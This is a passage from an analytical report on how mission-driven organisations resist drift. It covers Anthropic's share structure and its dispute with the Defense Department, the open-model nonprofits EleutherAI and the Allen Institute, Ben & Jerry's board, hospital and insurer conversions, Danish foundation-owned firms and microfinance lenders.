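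### Protection from investors, power for founders

The argument for this structure is that investors cannot force Anthropic to put profit first. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. A hostile bidder could buy every share on the market and still elect no directors, which blocks the takeovers that Hart and Zingales blamed for amoral drift. According to KSL, Anthropic told investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

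This protection has mattered more as Anthropic's need for capital has grown. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and from a private sale of stock to seven technology companies. It has also committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Anthropic sold them stock without votes, although in most companies suppliers who invested this much would expect board seats.

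A supplier can influence Anthropic without voting shares, because its contracts govern when money becomes available and what happens if Anthropic misses its rent, and because Anthropic could not quickly replace so much computing capacity. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. Competitors also exert commercial pressure, which share classes do not affect. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its AI research.

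The objection to the structure is that it concentrates power in the founders. Popular AI argues that a small group's judgments about safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude, Anthropic's AI, for years, and that customers and stockholders can do little about it. Anthropic's founders now have a majority much like the one Musk demanded at OpenAI in 2017, though they must agree among themselves to use it, and the Trust elects most of the directors.

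Both sides describe the structure correctly. Taking votes from investors protects the mission only if whoever receives the votes is committed to it. The founders could have kept a majority against investors without having any say over the Trust, leaving the Trust free to supervise them. If the founders can remove the Trust with their employees' help, it protects the mission well from outsiders but poorly from founders who change their minds. The Trust should become stronger after the founders leave, because nobody will inherit their share.

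Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund may do a great deal of good, but its spending, like the OpenAI Foundation's grants, will not affect who controls the models.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, and Dario Amodei publicly refused the day before.

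President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. The label threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth, because other defense contractors might have to stop using Claude too. Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably punishment for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

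Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk to keep a limit on its technology, and one of its two exceptions was aimed directly at concentrated state power. The department answered that an elected government, not a private company, should decide which lawful uses of a military tool are acceptable. This is also a serious objection to founder control, because the same few people who refused this demand could agree to the next one, and the public could not vote on either decision.

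There is a good case that Anthropic's position in this dispute depended on its leaders rather than its legal form. Amodei negotiated with the department and announced the refusal. The Trust's directors did not become a majority until Narasimhan joined the board in April, and the founders did not yet have their special share. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation did not oblige it to refuse, and an ordinary company's directors could probably have refused too, by arguing that the two uses would damage the company's reputation or drive away staff.

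OpenAI's case supports the same conclusion. Despite its nonprofit's control and its Charter, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, so the two companies may have differed less over the limits than over how to secure them. Either way, nobody could have predicted from their charters which company would refuse.

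Anthropic's legal form may still have helped. Investors who disliked the refusal could not easily replace Amodei, since preferred stockholders elected only one director. But there is no public sign that they tried, so the dispute did not test Anthropic's protection against its investors.

### Open models from EleutherAI

DeepMind and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers, so users cannot download them. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 that people could download. One of the group's stated aims, to ensure that people outside a handful of companies can study such models, is an anti-concentration mission.

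EleutherAI's volunteers first assembled the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text for training models. They then published increasingly large models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the processors, and Google had provided computing for earlier work. EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit in 2023, with support from the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face and the design company Canva, among others.

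By then EleutherAI had given up its first project, which was to match the largest models. It kept its purpose but concentrated on helping researchers understand how models work, which takes much less money than building a model that can compete with OpenAI's. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, with copies saved at many points during training so researchers could watch abilities develop. In 2025 it and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text.

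### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has had steadier support. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded it in 2014 and funded it, and his estate continued the funding after he died in 2018. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the institute's work on open models for science, with slightly more than half coming from Nvidia.

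The institute publishes far more than most companies that call their models open. For its Olmo models, it releases the weights, the training data, the code and versions from different stages of training, which is more than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. With these, other researchers can trace an answer back to the training text, or change one step of the training and repeat it.

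The Allen Institute for AI's models are much smaller than those of its competitors. The largest version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Almost a year earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a model with 671 billion parameters. Parameter counts are a crude measure, and Olmo 3 performs well for its size, but the institute cannot close the gap with the money it has. Anthropic's commitments for one year are about 465 times the entire 2025 grant. The institute also struggles to keep its people. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026, and Microsoft soon hired him and several of his senior colleagues.

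EleutherAI and the Allen Institute have kept their missions, and neither has closed its models to earn money. But they have not prevented control of the most capable models from concentrating in companies. Donations were enough for Let's Encrypt to serve most of the web, but they do not cover the cost of the largest AI models.

The two nonprofits have had more success at keeping knowledge open. A university can still use their published work to learn how to train a language model, and anyone may copy and modify what they release. People who want a more powerful model to run on their own computers mostly depend on companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those companies publish weights because it currently suits their business, and have made no binding promise to release the next model.

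## Evidence from outside technology: Ben & Jerry's, converted hospitals and foundation-owned firms

Only about a dozen technology nonprofits and mission-bound companies have records detailed enough to study, too few to determine why some of them drifted from their missions. Even if each of the six questions had only two possible answers, there would be 64 combinations, and a dozen organizations could cover at most 12 of them. In practice they cover fewer, because features such as high capital needs and outside investors tend to occur together.

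Hospitals, Danish companies and lenders to the poor have faced similar choices in much larger numbers than technology nonprofits, so researchers can compare those that changed their legal form with similar ones that did not. But few of them had a mission to prevent concentrated power, and most needed far less money than an AI company does. The closest match to OpenAI and Anthropic is one company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

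### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study mission guardians who choose their own successors and whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests. They know of only three companies that have had such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics usually say that guardians give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and nothing rewards them for succeeding.

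Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. Its share price fell by about half in the 1990s, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $43.60 a share, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a note by a New York University law student. Unilever accepted unusual terms to get the deal. Independent directors held nine of the 11 board seats and elected their own successors. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

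For two decades, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy.

In July 2021 the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the directors objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Israeli law barred Zinger from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the West Bank. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly disowned that sentence. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Zinger sued.

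Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors, who had tried to end those sales, lost any power to stop them. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own purpose.

Ben & Jerry's directors sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

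In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the second lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, but let them challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, and a spokeswoman said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the existing foundation plans to suspend operations on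 December 31 unless it wins a legal challenge over its lost funding.

### What three companies can show

Fried and Reiter interpret the events of November 2023 at OpenAI the same way. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and afterward Altman was still in charge while several safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter therefore favor letting a supermajority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's original design did. They expect the threat of removal to discourage reckless decisions, though they accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also expect investors to leave the guardians alone when humanity really is at risk, partly for fear of public criticism.

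Fried and Reiter's evidence that the guardians harmed investors is weaker than it first appears. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week. A news report they cite attributed the fall to commodity prices, and another linked the chief executive's departure to a failed takeover and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

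They argue that the West Bank decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which they describe as sustainability, philanthropy, support for nonprofits, and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. But the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes from the company's articles also includes working against injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace. The directors therefore had some basis for thinking the decision fell within their mission, though it may have been a bad way to pursue it.

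The larger problem is that the sample is too small to establish a failure rate. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both had a crisis, although Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without an open one. Boards chosen by investors also make disastrous decisions, so a fair test would have to compare the two kinds of board.

Nobody has tested the proposed remedy either. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried suggested that others might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Guardians matter most when a product is both very profitable and dangerous to outsiders, which is also when investors would gain most by removing them. Fried and Reiter's remedy depends on investors choosing not to remove them in that situation.

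Van den Hoek took a more favorable view of Ben & Jerry's board, finding it "surprisingly resilient", mainly because its directors stayed independent and kept suing the company's owner. The note ranks private ownership with limits on selling shares as the best way to protect a company's mission, followed by reserved board seats such as those at Ben & Jerry's. Veto rights, capped returns, mission statements and promises in a merger agreement all rank lower. Van den Hoek wrote before the spin-off and expected the reserved seats to survive it, but Magnum forced out the chair within days.

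The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because van den Hoek asked whether the board stayed independent and Fried and Reiter asked what it achieved. Together they suggest that letting guardians choose their successors protects a mission only if somebody can enforce that right. After the merger, Unilever owned the company it had made its promises to, and no attorney general supervised those promises as the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's. The case is therefore most useful as evidence about who picks the board and who outside can block a change, and offers little evidence about raising capital, since Ben & Jerry's had one rich owner and did not need to persuade new investors.

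### Hospitals that became for-profit

US hospitals provide much larger samples. When a company buys a nonprofit hospital, the money from the sale normally goes to a charity, often a new foundation, because the hospital's assets must keep serving a charitable purpose. Researchers can follow the hospital under its new owner.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. The researchers found no significant difference in how death rates changed among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. The converted hospitals did not start treating fewer poor patients either.

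An earlier study by Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan, *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), found that deaths increased in the first one to two years after conversion, while staffing fell and profits rose sharply. The harm was much smaller after that. These findings fit Hansmann's theory that owners are most tempted to cut quality where customers cannot see it. Medicare began publishing hospitals' results in the 2000s, which may be one reason the later study found no harm.

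Studies of charity care also disagree. Kenneth Thorpe, Curtis Florence and Eric Seiber (2000) found that hospitals provided less unpaid care after converting. Gary Young and Kamal Desai (1999) studied conversions in California, Florida and Texas and found no general decline. Hospitals often convert because they are losing money, so some would have cut charity care, or closed, under nonprofit ownership too. Comparing converted hospitals with similar hospitals only partly corrects for this.

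### Insurers and the price of a charity

The insurers are more relevant to concentrated power, because some of them dominated their markets. Leemore Dafny (2019) studied nonprofit Blue Cross and Blue Shield health plans that became for-profit in 11 states. Converting plans with a large market share raised premiums, and so did their competitors. Dafny found no such increase where the converting plan's share was small. The plans with large shares had apparently not used their full market power until they became for-profit.

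These conversions also show how much the public's share can depend on regulators. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. It first argued that it owed nothing to charity because the parent was still a nonprofit. State officials and consumer groups disagreed, and in 1996 two new foundations received more than $3 billion in cash and shares.

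In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner stopped the insurer CareFirst from converting to a for-profit company and selling itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. He found that the board had not properly sought the best price and that executives stood to receive large bonuses. When Empire Blue Cross converted in 2002, New York's legislature claimed 95 percent of the proceeds for the state and left 5 percent for a foundation.

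Regulators can value an insurer from its profits and what buyers have paid for similar companies. Neither method works well for an AI company that is losing money and might become worth trillions. Paying the charity in shares, as OpenAI did, lets it gain if the company turns out to be worth more than anyone expected, but doesn't determine how large the charity's stake should be.

The insurers' experience is a good guide to who outside a technology nonprofit can block a change, since the same kinds of state officials reviewed OpenAI. It is less useful for understanding capital needs, because an established insurer already has customers and income when it converts.

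### Companies that foundations own

In Denmark, foundations control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The foundations have no owners. The state supervises them and must approve changes to their charters. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the drugmaker's shares but about 77 percent of the votes, so the company can raise money from investors without the foundation giving up control.

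In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies survived longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) had found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well financially as companies with other owners. Self-appointed owners can evidently run a profitable business for a long time.

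Much of this success may come from selection. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so companies that fail early rarely become foundation-owned. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but not easily for a founder's judgment or the strength of a product. Their results show that foundation-owned companies can perform well, but are much weaker evidence that foundation ownership is the cause.

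Henry Hansmann and Thomsen partly avoided this problem by comparing more than 100 foundation-owned companies with one another. Companies tended to be more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management, for example by sharing fewer directors with it. The study measured profit rather than loyalty to a mission, but it supports the worry about OpenAI, where most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

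Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Novo Nordisk and the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, should not reassure investors in OpenAI. Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation needs profits to fund medical research, and Hershey's controlling charitable trust needs them to fund a school for poor children, so both have little reason to sacrifice profit. But the OpenAI Foundation's mission may require it to forgo a profitable product. The distinction is sound, although the OpenAI Foundation also gains from profits through its 26 percent stake.

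A conflict can still arise, as it did at Hershey. In 2002 its trustees planned to sell the company so that the trust would not depend on a single business. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the company's hometown, and the trustees abandoned the plan. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. As with .org, an attorney general helped stop a sale that the charter allowed, but here the charity probably lost money as a result.

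The Danish research is relevant to who can amend the charter and who picks the board, but it is a poor guide to companies that need very large amounts of capital early. Novo Nordisk built its business over a century and could pay for much of its growth from profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise billions of dollars before they made a profit.

### Mission drift among lenders to the poor

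Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many started as charities and later took money from investors. Researchers usually measure their drift away from serving the poor by average loan size, since poorer people tend to borrow less. A lender whose loans grow may have moved on to better-off customers.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm followed lenders in many countries over 11 years. Average loans did not grow across the industry, and lenders did not shift toward city customers. But lenders with higher profits or higher costs tended to make larger loans. High costs can lead a lender to drift from its mission without anyone becoming greedy. Ten loans of $100 take much more work than one loan of $1,000, so an inefficient lender has a reason to prefer the larger one.

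Bert D'Espallier and colleagues (2017) looked more directly at lenders that changed from charities into companies with shareholders. After the change, the average loan grew, which suggests mission drift, but interest rates fell as the lenders became more efficient. Some borrowers probably lost access while others got cheaper credit.

Loan size is also an imperfect measure, as Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz explained in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011). Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor customers who each borrow $200. If they repay, expand their businesses and borrow $300 next time, the average loan grows by half although the lender still serves the same people. A lender may also raise its average by making a few large loans to pay for many small ones.

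Of the six questions, these studies are most relevant to who pays and how much capital the mission needs. They fit AI companies better than the Danish research does in one respect, because many lenders took on investors when donations could no longer pay for their growth. But a lender can grow one branch at a time, while an AI company has to pay for a large computing cluster before it knows what the model will earn. Researchers also have no measure of an anti-concentration mission equivalent to loan size. The number of published models doesn't show who controls the best ones, and a count of board votes would have missed the power that Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had in 2023.
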